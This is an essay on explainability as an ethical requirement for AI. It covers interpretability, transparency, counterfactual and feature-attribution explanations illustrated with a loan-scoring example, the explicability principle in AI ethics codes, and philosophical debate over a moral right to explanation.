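# Explainability as an Ethical Requirement for AI, and the Claim That AI Makes Decisions More Transparent and Objective

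## What explainability, transparency and opacity mean

Explainability is the degree to which a person can be told, in terms they can use, why a system produced an output or how it behaves in general. It became an ethical issue because computer models now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and the people who build and run some of these models cannot say how a model reached a particular answer. Many codes of AI ethics therefore require that AI systems' decisions be explainable to the decision-subject, the person the decision concerns. Other writers hold that algorithms can make decisions more transparent than human judgement, and more objective, in the sense of more consistent, more accurate or less partial. Whether these two positions are really opposed depends a good deal on what "explainable" and "transparent" mean, and writers on the subject use both words loosely.

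### Written rules and learned models

A programmer can write a decision system by hand. For example, a bank's credit committee chooses conditions, such as a minimum income and no default in the past three years, and the programmer writes them into a program that applies them to every applicant. Someone chose each condition, so anyone who wonders why it is there can in principle ask them.

Developers build a learned system from past cases, perhaps 50,000 old loans for which they know the borrower's income, payment record and years in the job, and whether the borrower repaid. They choose a general form of formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure then sets the numbers, typically by predicting the outcome of each loan, measuring the error, adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeating this many times. The developers check the result on loans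 they left out of the training. They chose the data, the form of the formula and the measure of error, but nobody decided to subtract ten points for a missed payment, because the training procedure derived that number from the data.

A learned model can be easy to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example with three rules that use only a defendant's age and number of past crimes to predict a new arrest. An algorithm found the rules by searching data for if-then patterns, and they predict as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use for the same purpose. Conventional software does not always stay readable. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, describes complex systems that different parties add to over the years until only specialists can follow them.

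### Interpretable, transparent, explainable

"Interpretability" is the worst defined of the three notions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what that meant, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the term ill-defined. For decisions about people, it is enough to define an interpretable model narrowly, as one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short points table. This is close to the strictest of Lipton's tests, which is whether a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The two weaker tests are whether each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, and whether anyone understands the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it converges on a single solution. A weighted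 sum with 10,000 terms can pass both weaker tests and fail the strict one. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable as such, since a long rule list may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

Transparency is the availability of information about a decision process (its data, rules, purpose, performance and use), whether or not anyone understands it. Some philosophers include understanding in the definition. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, counts a system as transparent to a person to the extent that they are in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. This definition usefully makes transparency relative to a person and a matter of degree, but it conflates access with comprehension, even though someone can have full access to the information and understand none of it.

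A company can be transparent without having an interpretable model, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a company publishes all of its model's code, parameters and training data. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, grant that such a disclosure might count as a complete explanation of the model's decisions, but add that no human recipient could comprehend it. A lender that scores applicants with a short points table and keeps the table secret has an interpretable model but is not transparent, because applicants could follow the table if they were allowed to see it.

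Explainability requires neither. The secretive lender can tell a refused applicant which fact led to the refusal and still keep the table secret. The company can run a separate method on its unreadable model to explain one output after the fact, which is called a post-hoc explanation. A survey by Arrieta and colleagues, which *NEWRON* (2021) summarises, describes interpretability as a passive feature of a model and explainability as active, covering what people do to make the model's workings clear.

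SCHUFA, a credit bureau with data on about 68 million people in Germany, was still keeping its scoring formula secret in 2022, officially to prevent manipulation (Basic Thinking, 2022). In March 2026 it introduced a new score that consumers can calculate for themselves, although the older scores for particular industries will not disappear entirely until the end of 2028 (Fiedler, 2026). The new score adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. For the age of a person's oldest bank contract, SCHUFA gives no points in the first three months, 3 points after that, 12 after a year, 23 at four years, 49 at ten and 69 at twenty. Someone with no bank contract gets 18 points, more than a customer of one year's standing, on the ground that a person without an account cannot overdraw it. Some people may find this rule odd, but nobody outside SCHUFA could have questioned it before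 the points table was public.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot access or understand how it reached an output. Chesterman and Vaassen both trace opacity to secrecy, lack of expertise and the complexity of the model, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after a car chase, citing an assessment by the program COMPAS that he was a high risk to the community. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could question how the program had scored him, because the company treats the formula as a trade secret. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) quotes the company's documentation, which describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five quantities, including age and history of violence, but gives the weights only as the letter w. When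 the researchers tried to reconstruct the score from Florida court data, it did not seem to depend on age in the linear way the documentation describes. They could not confirm this, since only the company can check. This kind of opacity comes from secrecy, so a court could remove it by ordering the company to disclose the formula.

A system can be opaque only to people who lack the expertise to understand it. The documents are available, but the reader cannot read code or does not know what a regression is. Courts and governments routinely call experts in such cases, as Chesterman observes, but a person refused a loan usually has no expert to call. Even SCHUFA's published table confuses some people. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), collects complaints from March to May 2026 in which customers write that they cannot tell which factors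 lowered their score, and that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general remarks. The federation chose striking cases, so they do not show how common the problem is.

A system can be so complex that it remains opaque even after its owner discloses it and experts examine it. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain. He calls this opacity "natural", a slightly strange word given that someone chose to use that type of model. It is the hardest of the three kinds to remove. Secrecy can also hide it, so a court that orders a company to hand over its model may only then discover that experts cannot interpret the several million numbers it contains.

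### A loan decided by points

An invented lender makes the remaining distinctions easier to see. It scores each applicant by the formula

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years in the job

and lends to anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000, one missed payment and three years in the job scores 20 − 10 + 6 = 16, and the lender refuses.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a system to return another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else the same. The applicant is four points short of the required 20. Each thousand of income is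 worth half a point, so an income of 48,000 would have closed the gap. Five years in the job, at two points a year, would also have closed it. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 26. A combination of changes, such as an income of 44,000 and four years in the job, would also have brought the score to 20.

All of these are true at once, and the lender has to choose which to mention. Wachter and colleagues give priority to the smallest change that would have altered the result, but someone must first decide whether 8,000 more in income is a smaller change than two more years in the job. They suggest that several counterfactuals will often be more useful than one, and that the choice should take account of what a person can change. An applicant can't undo a missed payment but can wait two years. Recourse is the ability to change one's circumstances to get the decision one wants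 in future. If the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, the applicant instead needs contestability, the ability to show that the past decision was wrong and have it reversed. A statement about the missed payment may serve both purposes, but raising one's income to 48,000 does not correct the record.

A feature attribution instead shows how much each input contributed to the score. It divides the output among the inputs, which requires a point of comparison. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 44,000, 0.2 missed payments and five years in the job, and so scores 22 − 2 + 10 = 30. The refused applicant scores 14 points less. Lundberg and Lee (2017) show in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that for a weighted sum, if the inputs are treated as independent, each input's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

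| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.5 | 40 | 44 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −10 | 1 | 0.2 | −8 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 3 | 5 | −4 |

The shares add up to the whole gap of −14. The missed payment accounts for more than half of it, and income for very little. But the shares measure the applicant's distance from the average, not from the pass mark of 20, so the applicant cannot learn from them what would have been enough. They also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Compared with a successful applicant who has the same income, no missed payments and no time in the job (score 20), the applicant's three years in the job add 6 points instead of subtracting 4.

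### One decision, the whole system, and whether either is right

Both methods explain a single decision, which researchers call a local explanation. A global explanation describes how a model treats applicants in general. The refused applicant may only want a local explanation. A regulator, or a journalist who suspects that the lender turns away too many young people, needs a global one, which no single refusal letter provides. The difference hardly matters for the points table, because anyone with the formula and the pass mark can work out every individual case.

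Neither sort of explanation shows that a decision was justified. The applicant can know exactly how the score of 16 was calculated and still ask why a missed payment takes away as many points as five years in the job add, or why time in the job should count at all. One complaint about the new SCHUFA score is "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" The customer objects to the criterion, which is public. SCHUFA awards up to 94 points for the time a person has lived at their current address because, it says, people who moved in recently run into payment difficulties more often. For comparison, a payment default that has since been settled takes away at most 164 points on SCHUFA's scale for payment defaults.

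If the statistics are sound, the reason supports the prediction. But default rates alone cannot settle whether a lender may count a house move against someone who has always paid, which is partly a question of fairness. Mattioli and colleagues point out more generally that being able to explain a model does not establish that its use is justifiable. People may even first learn from an explanation that a decision was indefensible.

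### From three weights to millions

Suppose the lender replaces the table with a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple calculations that feed into one another, with ten million parameters. Even if the lender published all of them, an applicant who performed one multiplication a second, one for each parameter, would need about 116 days, working nonstop, to reproduce the score, and would still not know the reasons for it. The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee put it, but people need a simpler stand-in to understand a complex one.

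Counterfactuals still work fairly well for a network. Nobody can solve it for income as one solves the formula, but the lender can feed in altered applications until one passes. Wachter and colleagues favour counterfactuals because they describe how the result depends on facts about the applicant without describing the inside of the model. The points table also guarantees that if an income of 48,000 is enough, so is 50,000. An ordinary network loses this guarantee unless its developers have forced the score to rise with income, a constraint that Rudin mentions.

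Attribution is harder to compute and interpret in a network, where the effect of one input may depend on all the others. In the table, a missed payment takes ten points off any applicant's score. Suppose instead that a model takes off 12 points for a missed payment and a short time in the job together, but nothing for either alone. Starting from an applicant with neither, whichever is added second appears to account for the whole loss. Lundberg and Lee's method averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. The result, called a Shapley value after a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings, is −6 for each. Yet removing either one would restore all 12 points. With twenty inputs there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the shares.

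Faithfulness is the degree to which a stand-in explanation describes what actually produced the output. It isn't in question for the points table, because the formula that explains the score also produced it. But any post-hoc explanation of the network may be unfaithful, and some methods do badly. This also affects arguments about justification. A critic of the table can object to the two points it gives for each year in the job. The network has no single number for the weight of a year in the job, so a critic has to trust an explanation to know what to object to.

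## How explainability became a principle of AI ethics, and whether it is one

In 2018 AI4People, a European forum chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, proposed five principles for AI. Four came from medical ethics. The fifth, "explicability", was new, and it gave explainability a formal place in AI ethics. By then so many organisations had published principles that Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, feared a "market for principles" in which people would choose the ones they liked.

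### From 47 principles to five

Floridi and Cowls compared six declarations from 2017 and 2018: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration, and statements by the engineers' association IEEE, an ethics group advising the European Commission, a committee of the British House of Lords, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups. They counted 47 principles, leaving out the five of Asilomar's 23 that concern research and five of the Partnership's eight. They sorted the 47 under the four principles that medical ethicists commonly use: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy (leaving people to make their own decisions) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly).

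They thought the four principles did not cover everything, so they added explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They reasoned that a small part of humanity is building systems that change the lives of almost everyone else, and that the other four principles are hard to apply to systems people don't understand. People need some understanding of what a system is doing to tell whether it does good or harm. They cannot sensibly decide what to delegate to it unless they know how it would act in their place. To hold someone to account for a bad outcome, they have to know why it happened.

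Explicability is therefore broader than explainability, and a system can have either of its two parts without the other. A bank's board can accept full responsibility for a neural network that nobody at the bank understands. Conversely, a clerk may be able to follow every line of a points table even though its designer left years ago and nobody is now responsible for it.

Floridi and Cowls find explicability in all six declarations, whereas only four state autonomy explicitly. But the wording varies a good deal. The Asilomar principles use "transparency", the House of Lords committee uses "intelligibility", and the Partnership on AI wants systems to be "understandable and interpretable". A company can meet a demand for transparency without making its system intelligible.

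### How the principle spread

In April 2019, an independent expert group set up by the European Commission adopted explicability as one of four principles in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. Floridi, who was a member of the group, and Cowls report that the guidelines largely adopted their framework.

The group also softened the demand by accepting that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases it asked for other measures, such as records for tracing and auditing the system, and openness about what the system can do. In the group's view, how much explanation is necessary depends on how serious a mistake would be.

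The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, followed in May 2019 with the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes transparency and explainability one principle and accountability another, whereas Floridi had joined them. Under the current text, from 2024, organisations should give people plain information about the factors or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". They should also give anyone harmed by the output the information needed to challenge it, and this provision has no such qualification. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions have endorsed these principles.

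Transparency was by then the most common principle in AI ethics. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found it in 73 of the 84 documents they reviewed for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). They counted disclosure and communication as well as explainability, so the figure overstates support for explaining individual decisions. A later review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) found growing agreement on transparency, but no principle common to all the documents and sharp disagreement about what to do in practice.

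### A fifth principle, or a means to the other four?

Some philosophers agree that explainability is important but deny that it is a moral principle. They argue that a moral principle states something that matters in itself, such as avoiding harm, whereas explainability matters only when it serves something else. For example, a radiologist should be able to explain what a program found in a scan because an unnoticed error could injure the patient, and because a patient who does not know the grounds for a decision cannot properly consent to treatment or appeal on equal terms with other patients. Non-maleficence, autonomy and justice already cover these reasons. Few people feel wronged by an unexplained shopping recommendation, because none of the four principles is at stake. On this view, explainability is either needed to apply the principles or a demand that follows from them, so there is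 no reason to add it to the list. Floridi and Cowls seem to concede the point when they describe explicability as "enabling the other principles".

Defenders of the fifth principle answer that the critics expect too much of a principle. On one established view in medical ethics, the four principles are halfway between moral theories and rules for particular cases, so people who disagree about whether consequences or duties matter most can still agree on them. Explicability can also be halfway between the two, even if it serves to help people apply the other four. Medical ethicists have already proposed one principle of this kind, under which people should arrange matters so that the basic values support one another instead of conflicting.

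The defenders illustrate their view with a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A hospital could use it to decide whom to admit and whom to treat as outpatients. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because asthmatic patients in the data had received especially aggressive treatment and so had died less often. A doctor who spots this mistake can have it corrected, but cannot know how many other mistakes remain. A doctor who uses the model anyway seems to act wrongly even before anyone is harmed.

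Critics of the fifth principle can condemn this doctor too, since non-maleficence forbids imposing undue risks of harm as well as causing harm. It is hard to find a case the two sides would judge differently. Both think explicability is important but rank it below the other four principles, and they disagree largely about whether to call it a "principle".

The worry about a double standard has more substance. Doctors often act on hunches they cannot put into words, so much of ordinary medicine might violate a principle against decisions nobody can explain. Defenders of the principle reply that training and professional norms explain a doctor's decisions even when the doctor can't. Training and norms may explain why doctors generally order a certain test, but they are less able to explain why a particular doctor sent a particular patient home.

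### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that explanations should be required for decisions, not for the systems or people that make them. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but accepts a shrug when she suddenly starts dancing. He thinks it is as misguided to require that AI in general be explicable as it would be to require this of children.

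One of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it recognises them with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins would judge the program by these figures and not ask for its reasons. He thinks it cannot cause harm, because an operator whom it fails to alert is no worse off than without it. But he mentions in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one. The risk therefore depends on how operators use the output.

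AI4People asked for explanations only where AI makes "socially significant decisions", which would exclude many harmless uses. Robbins replies that once someone has specified which decisions need explaining, the principle is no longer about AI, because a human loan officer owes the same explanation. That seems right, although there may still be a practical reason to single out AI, because a bank cannot ask a neural network for reasons the way it can ask a loan officer.

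Robbins's dilemma concerns decisions that do need an explanation. He takes the purpose of an explanation to be human control, meaning that someone can accept, challenge or overrule the output. Suppose a program refuses a loan, and the listed reasons are that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer can overrule the refusal, knowing that height and skin colour are not acceptable grounds. If the program approves someone because their income is high relative to their rent, the officer can accept that. But if the officer already knows which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, a programmer could write them into a conventional program, and the bank would not need machine learning.

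If nobody knows which considerations are acceptable, the explanation can't justify the decision. If a diagnostic program cited the exact colour of a patient's eyes, no doctor could say whether this was a good reason until researchers had tested it. Robbins grants that such a discovery might be valuable, but once researchers had confirmed it, a programmer could write eye colour into a conventional program.

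The argument is too quick, because someone can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. A loan officer may be sure that missed payments matter but have no idea whether one should lower an applicant's score by ten points or four. Training on past loans can supply the number. If the result is a short points table, the officer can also read it, so the bank gets the benefit of machine learning without the opacity. It is also easier to recognise a bad reason than to list all the good ones in advance. The dilemma has more force against a model that combines thousands of inputs in ways nobody has a view about.

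### Trust for one person, autonomy for another

Robbins concludes that the explanation should go to the user of the system, such as the loan officer, because applicants usually cannot judge whether their ratio of debt to income justifies a refusal. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, objects that explanations have two functions and that Robbins recognises only one. An explanation serves the decision-maker's autonomy, since a doctor who does not know how a program arrived at a cancer diagnosis is poorly placed to decide whether to follow it, or to answer for it to the patient. It also serves the decision-subject's trust. Applicants who cannot fully evaluate an explanation still need it, along with other information. Robbins allows, in another footnote, that applicants may need explanations to contest a decision or to learn what they could change.

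Cheon is interested in whether trust is warranted, not in whether people feel it. To deserve trust, someone must be competent and must respond to the interests of those who depend on them. Software cannot respond to people's interests, so he applies the idea to the whole arrangement of developers, users, rules and software. People can reasonably trust a pill without knowing how it works if it has proved safe and effective. In his view, an algorithm that helps decide on a loan or a prison sentence is different, because people expect the procedure to be fair, and nobody can tell whether an opaque procedure is fair.

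This is a good reason to explain the system to someone who can check it, perhaps an auditor, but it does not show that the applicant must receive an explanation. Contestability is a better argument for explaining the decision to the applicant, since the applicant may be the only person who knows that the bank's records wrongly show a missed payment.

Cheon also proposes treating explicability as a prima facie duty, like the duty to keep a promise, which holds unless something weightier overrides it. He limits it to morally significant uses. The greater accuracy of an opaque diagnostic program might override it, and so might an emergency that leaves no time for explanations. Since he values explicability for the sake of autonomy and trustworthiness, critics of the fifth principle could accept most of his proposal.

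### Whether explaining an output does any ethical good

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations of individual outputs have no ethical value. If someone can verify an output independently, they don't need the explanation. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, whatever features the program relied on. No such test exists for whether a program has picked the best job candidate. A correct explanation would be useful here, but Robbins thinks nobody could know that it was correct. The model has found patterns that people cannot put into words, so nobody can check a post-hoc method's description against them. He compares relying on these methods to asking outsiders to guess why a hiring committee chose a candidate, without letting them speak to the committee. He allows that such guesses can give scientists hypotheses to test.

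The biopsy example covers only one of the two kinds of error. Doctors take a biopsy when the program reports cancer, but they may not if it wrongly reports that a mole is harmless, and a strange explanation might have been the only warning. Some post-hoc explanations can also be checked. When a lender tells an applicant that an income of 48,000 would have been enough, anyone with access to the network can enter that figure and see whether the decision changes. Robbins's criticism is stronger against feature attributions, especially if a bank hopes to use them to discover whether its model has inferred applicants' race from their names and addresses.

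### What a lender would have to do

Suppose a lender wants to replace its points table with a more accurate neural network, but has no reliable way to explain the network's individual refusals. Robbins would not allow it, because refusing a loan requires an explanation. Cheon would let the lender argue that the gain in accuracy outweighs the duty to explain, but he considers such a trade-off legitimate only if the people it affects accept it. The critics of a fifth principle would ask whether audits and a good appeals process protect applicants from harm and unfairness as well as explanations would. If so, they would not object to the network.

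The EU expert group's guidelines would permit the lender to offer records and audits where it cannot give reasons. Under the OECD principles, it could argue that an explanation is not feasible, but it would still have to give refused applicants enough information to challenge the result. It is not obvious what information would be enough if nobody knows why the network refused them. Neither document is legally binding, and whether applicants have a moral right to an explanation is a separate question.

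The answers change if the bank uses the network only to detect fraud, freezing a card until the customer confirms a payment. Robbins sees no need for an explanation here, since the customer can say whether the payment is genuine. A principle that covered all AI would still require one, and might lead the bank to use a method that misses more fraud.

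## Whether people have a moral right to an explanation

A lender can have good reasons to explain its refusals without owing anyone an explanation. If applicants have a moral right to one, the lender owes it to them in particular, they can demand it, and the lender needs a better reason than inconvenience to withhold it. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have such a right, and that it is not limited to cases involving computers.

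One of her examples comes from Washington, D.C. In 2009 only eight percent of the city's eighth-graders were at grade level in mathematics. To improve its schools, the city introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, and used the results when deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complex, its developer kept the details secret, and teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues were dismissed this way, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure without being able to explain it.

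Vredenburgh, who takes the case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), compares it with that of Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Police officers who don't know the charge arrest K. He never learns the charge or the rules of the proceedings, and the authorities execute him about a year later. Because K. doesn't know the rules, he can't avoid punishment by following them or show that he followed them. Bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms, and Vredenburgh's argument covers both.

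### From an interest to a right

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a right to a protection if it serves a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, serves it better than the alternatives would, and comes at a tolerable cost.
2. In hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, informed self-advocacy is such an interest.
3. Opaque rules and opaque algorithms threaten it.
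4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives would.
5. Explanations come at a tolerable cost.
6. So people in such institutions have a right to explanations.

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights largely from T. M. Scanlon. On his view, rights limit powerful people's discretion where unlimited discretion would have unacceptable results. A burden is tolerable if nobody, including the applicant, the lender and third parties, could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it. Vredenburgh calls explanations "necessary" only in the sense that they do better than the alternatives. This makes her claim easier to defend than it sounds, but a critic need only find something that works better to refute it.

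Informed self-advocacy combines the abilities to represent one's interests to the people who make the rules, to plan according to the rules once they exist, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. A Washington teacher with all three could have argued against the measure before the city adopted it, adapted her teaching to it, and challenged a wrong score. The abilities also depend on one another, since it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a job if a clerical error can undo the effort and nobody will correct it.

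People at the top of a hierarchy can abuse their authority and often know little about the interests of those below, who know only some of the rules. But hierarchies are also useful, and Vredenburgh does not think every difference in power calls for explanations. She limits the right to public and private institutions that people cannot avoid, either because the institutions use coercion, as courts do, or because they distribute goods that people can hardly do without.

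### What decision-makers would owe

Vredenburgh distinguishes three kinds of explanation. An intentional explanation gives the reasons that moved someone to act. A causal explanation gives the cause of the action, which need not be a reason. For example, someone may fail to collect a friend from the airport because of an illness. A normative explanation gives the considerations that count in favour of the action, whether or not anyone acted on them. If a loan officer refuses an applicant, the officer's wish to avoid losses is part of an intentional explanation, and the fact that people with missed payments default more often is part of a normative one.

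In her view, decision-makers generally owe people both normative and causal explanations, and both must refer to the rules. The normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. Without knowing the rule and the reasons for it, people can hardly object to the rule or its application. She imagines a US regulator asking the public whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, without giving any background. Most people would not know what to consider, so their answers would do little to represent their interests.

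The causal explanation combines the rule with generalisations about what produces the results that the rule rewards. A lender would explain what generally helps borrowers repay, and which of these things its rules favour. It would not have to tell an applicant that an income of 48,000 would have reversed the refusal, as it would under the counterfactual approach that Wachter and colleagues recommend. Vredenburgh sees an advantage in the causal explanation, because people will then work on the qualities that matter instead of the proxies in the formula. But an applicant mainly wants to know what will get the loan, and careful budgeting may make someone a safer borrower without raising their score.

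People also need someone they can ask about a decision. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, claimants received notices denying them benefits for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. So Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers also owe people free access to experts and advocates. An advocate who sees many claimants may also notice a pattern that no single claimant could.

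How much explanation people can demand depends on the stakes and on what the institution distributes. The right does not apply when little is at stake. If a lot is at stake and the institution imposes harms or grants entitlements, the right requires procedures that give people a chance to learn how to follow the rules. If the institution instead distributes benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, and the free expert could be an AI system. US law makes a similar distinction. Lenders must give the principal reasons for every adverse credit decision, while employers have to justify a hiring practice only once there is evidence of discrimination.

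### Autonomy and consent

Vaassen reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own plans. He imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that handles all applications for government jobs and picks better candidates than any human team or rival program. People trust it, the government is accountable for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can have another system reconsider their case. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs applicants' answers to its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to work for higher grades or go on an exchange programme, or whether it was a mistake to give up the student union for an extra mathematics course.

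The example rules out the other usual complaints about opaque systems, such as error and unfairness, yet something still seems wrong. The remaining complaint concerns people's ability to plan, and they can have it years before anyone refuses them anything. This complaint therefore supports publishing guidance for future applicants more directly than it supports sending a letter to each rejected one.

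Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, begin their argument with consent. Companies ask people to agree to the use of their data, and this agreement means little unless people know roughly what they are agreeing to. But a company that uses machine learning often cannot say beforehand which data its model will rely on or what the model will infer from them. Kim and Routledge therefore compare asking for consent to making a promise. The company asks people to trust it about things it cannot yet describe, and its willingness to explain itself afterwards assures them that it deserves that trust.

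Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. Anyone the company has harmed or wronged can demand a remedial explanation of what happened and why. In 2019 Jamie Hansson and her husband applied for the Apple Card, and he received a credit limit twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Goldman Sachs, which developed the card with Apple, said that it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge think the company owed her more than this general statement, including an account of the specific features that determined her limit. People who have suffered no harm can demand an updating explanation, which helps them decide whether to keep trusting the company. Their example is a job seeker who has used a search engine for a year and then reads that algorithms can discriminate.

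Kim and Routledge hold that nothing else gives quite this assurance. That is a strong claim, since a company could also submit to outside audits or promise compensation. They also accept that the right loses much of its basis where nobody needs the person's consent. A court does not ask defendants to consent to a trial, so the argument does not show that Josef K. has a right to an explanation. It works best for services people are free to refuse, where Vredenburgh's argument is weakest.

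### Whether people need to speak for themselves

A critic could deny that self-advocacy matters that much. Perhaps people mostly want the right decision, and care about understanding a decision only because that helps them get the right one. If IMPACT had measured teaching perfectly, a bad teacher would have lost her job with or without an explanation.

Punishment is a good counterexample. Even if K. had broken some law, he could complain that he never had a chance to obey it. Many people accept that punishment is legitimate only if the person had that chance. The bad teacher's complaint is similar but weaker. A perfect measure would have scored her correctly, but if she had known what it rewarded, she might have become a better teacher before the city dismissed her.

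Banks are a less clear case of an institution people cannot avoid, because an applicant whom one bank refuses can try another. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, saying that a personalised explanation of any one scoring model would matter less if the government required banks to use several. The strength of the right therefore depends on the market. An applicant has some choice among five lenders that use different models, but almost none if all five buy the same score from the same bureau.

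### Whether there is an explanation to give

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) agrees that people have good reasons to want explanations. They may want to check that a decision was fair, to plan their next application, or to find out whether a system harms society. But she doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations these purposes require.

On Taylor's account, people can at least partly explain a decision by identifying a difference-maker, a factor without which the decision would have been different. How detailed the explanation must be depends on what the person needs it for. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because they have no long-term loan history. Knowing this may be enough for the applicant to plan, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, they must also know why loan history counts. It may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or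 it may merely correlate with wealth, in which case the rule could entrench existing inequality. To ask why it counts is to ask for a reason, and Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. In complex systems, it may be impossible to identify even the difference-makers.

Vaassen is more hopeful about difference-makers. He argues that people need to know how changes in the input affect the output, and that they can often learn this by testing a system without examining its inner workings. They don't need to know every pattern. It would be worth knowing that nearly every successful candidate must have a certain degree, but people would lose little by not knowing that a Twitter handle without numerals raised the chances of one narrow group of candidates by 0.02 percent. Vaassen grants that it is an open empirical question whether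 such methods give the right explanations reliably enough.

Vredenburgh also asks for less than Taylor thinks people need. She wants "functional transparency", meaning knowledge of the high-level rules that connect inputs to outputs, not of how the code runs. For a neural network, developers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether its answers match the network's on new cases. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) therefore reads her demand as one that post-hoc methods can meet, even if their explanations are somewhat inaccurate.

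A somewhat inaccurate rule may be good enough to help people plan. A lender that has replaced its points table with a neural network could truthfully tell people that missed payments usually count against them. Such a rule is less useful for contesting decisions. Suppose a set of simple rules matches the network's decisions in 95 of 100 cases, and an applicant is among the other five, approved under the rules but rejected by the network. The rules give a false explanation to this applicant, who may well have the best reason to complain.

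People can ask the bank for reasons instead of looking for them in the network. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, describe how people see decision systems as "hand puppets" of the institutions behind them, and ask both how an outcome came about and why it is right. Taylor accepts that a system might have reasons by proxy in this way, but points out that companies often keep their reasons secret too. This secrecy is hardly an objection to a right to an explanation, since the right exists partly to overcome it.

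The problem is harder when the bank uses a learned model, because nobody at the bank decided to count loan history, and so the bank has no reason for doing so that it could disclose. The bank can say that it chose the model because it predicts repayment, but this justifies every factor in the model equally and does not tell the applicant whether loan history is a stand-in for wealth. To answer that, the bank would have to investigate its own model and then decide whether it can defend what it finds. Finding the reasons behind a learned model's rules may take most of the effort, whereas Vredenburgh writes as if decision-makers who know their rules need only add the reasons for them.

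Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to condemn it, whatever the cause. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. This seems right for patterns across many people, since a regulator can compare refusal rates without understanding the network. But an applicant cannot learn from refusal rates that the bank has recorded a missed payment by mistake, or what to change before applying again. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

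### Whether something else would protect people better

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have a moral right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They examine the versions of the right they find most plausible: a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right to an explanation of a whole system, and a right based on what governments owe the public as a whole. They argue that the right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar matters of social and scientific policy.

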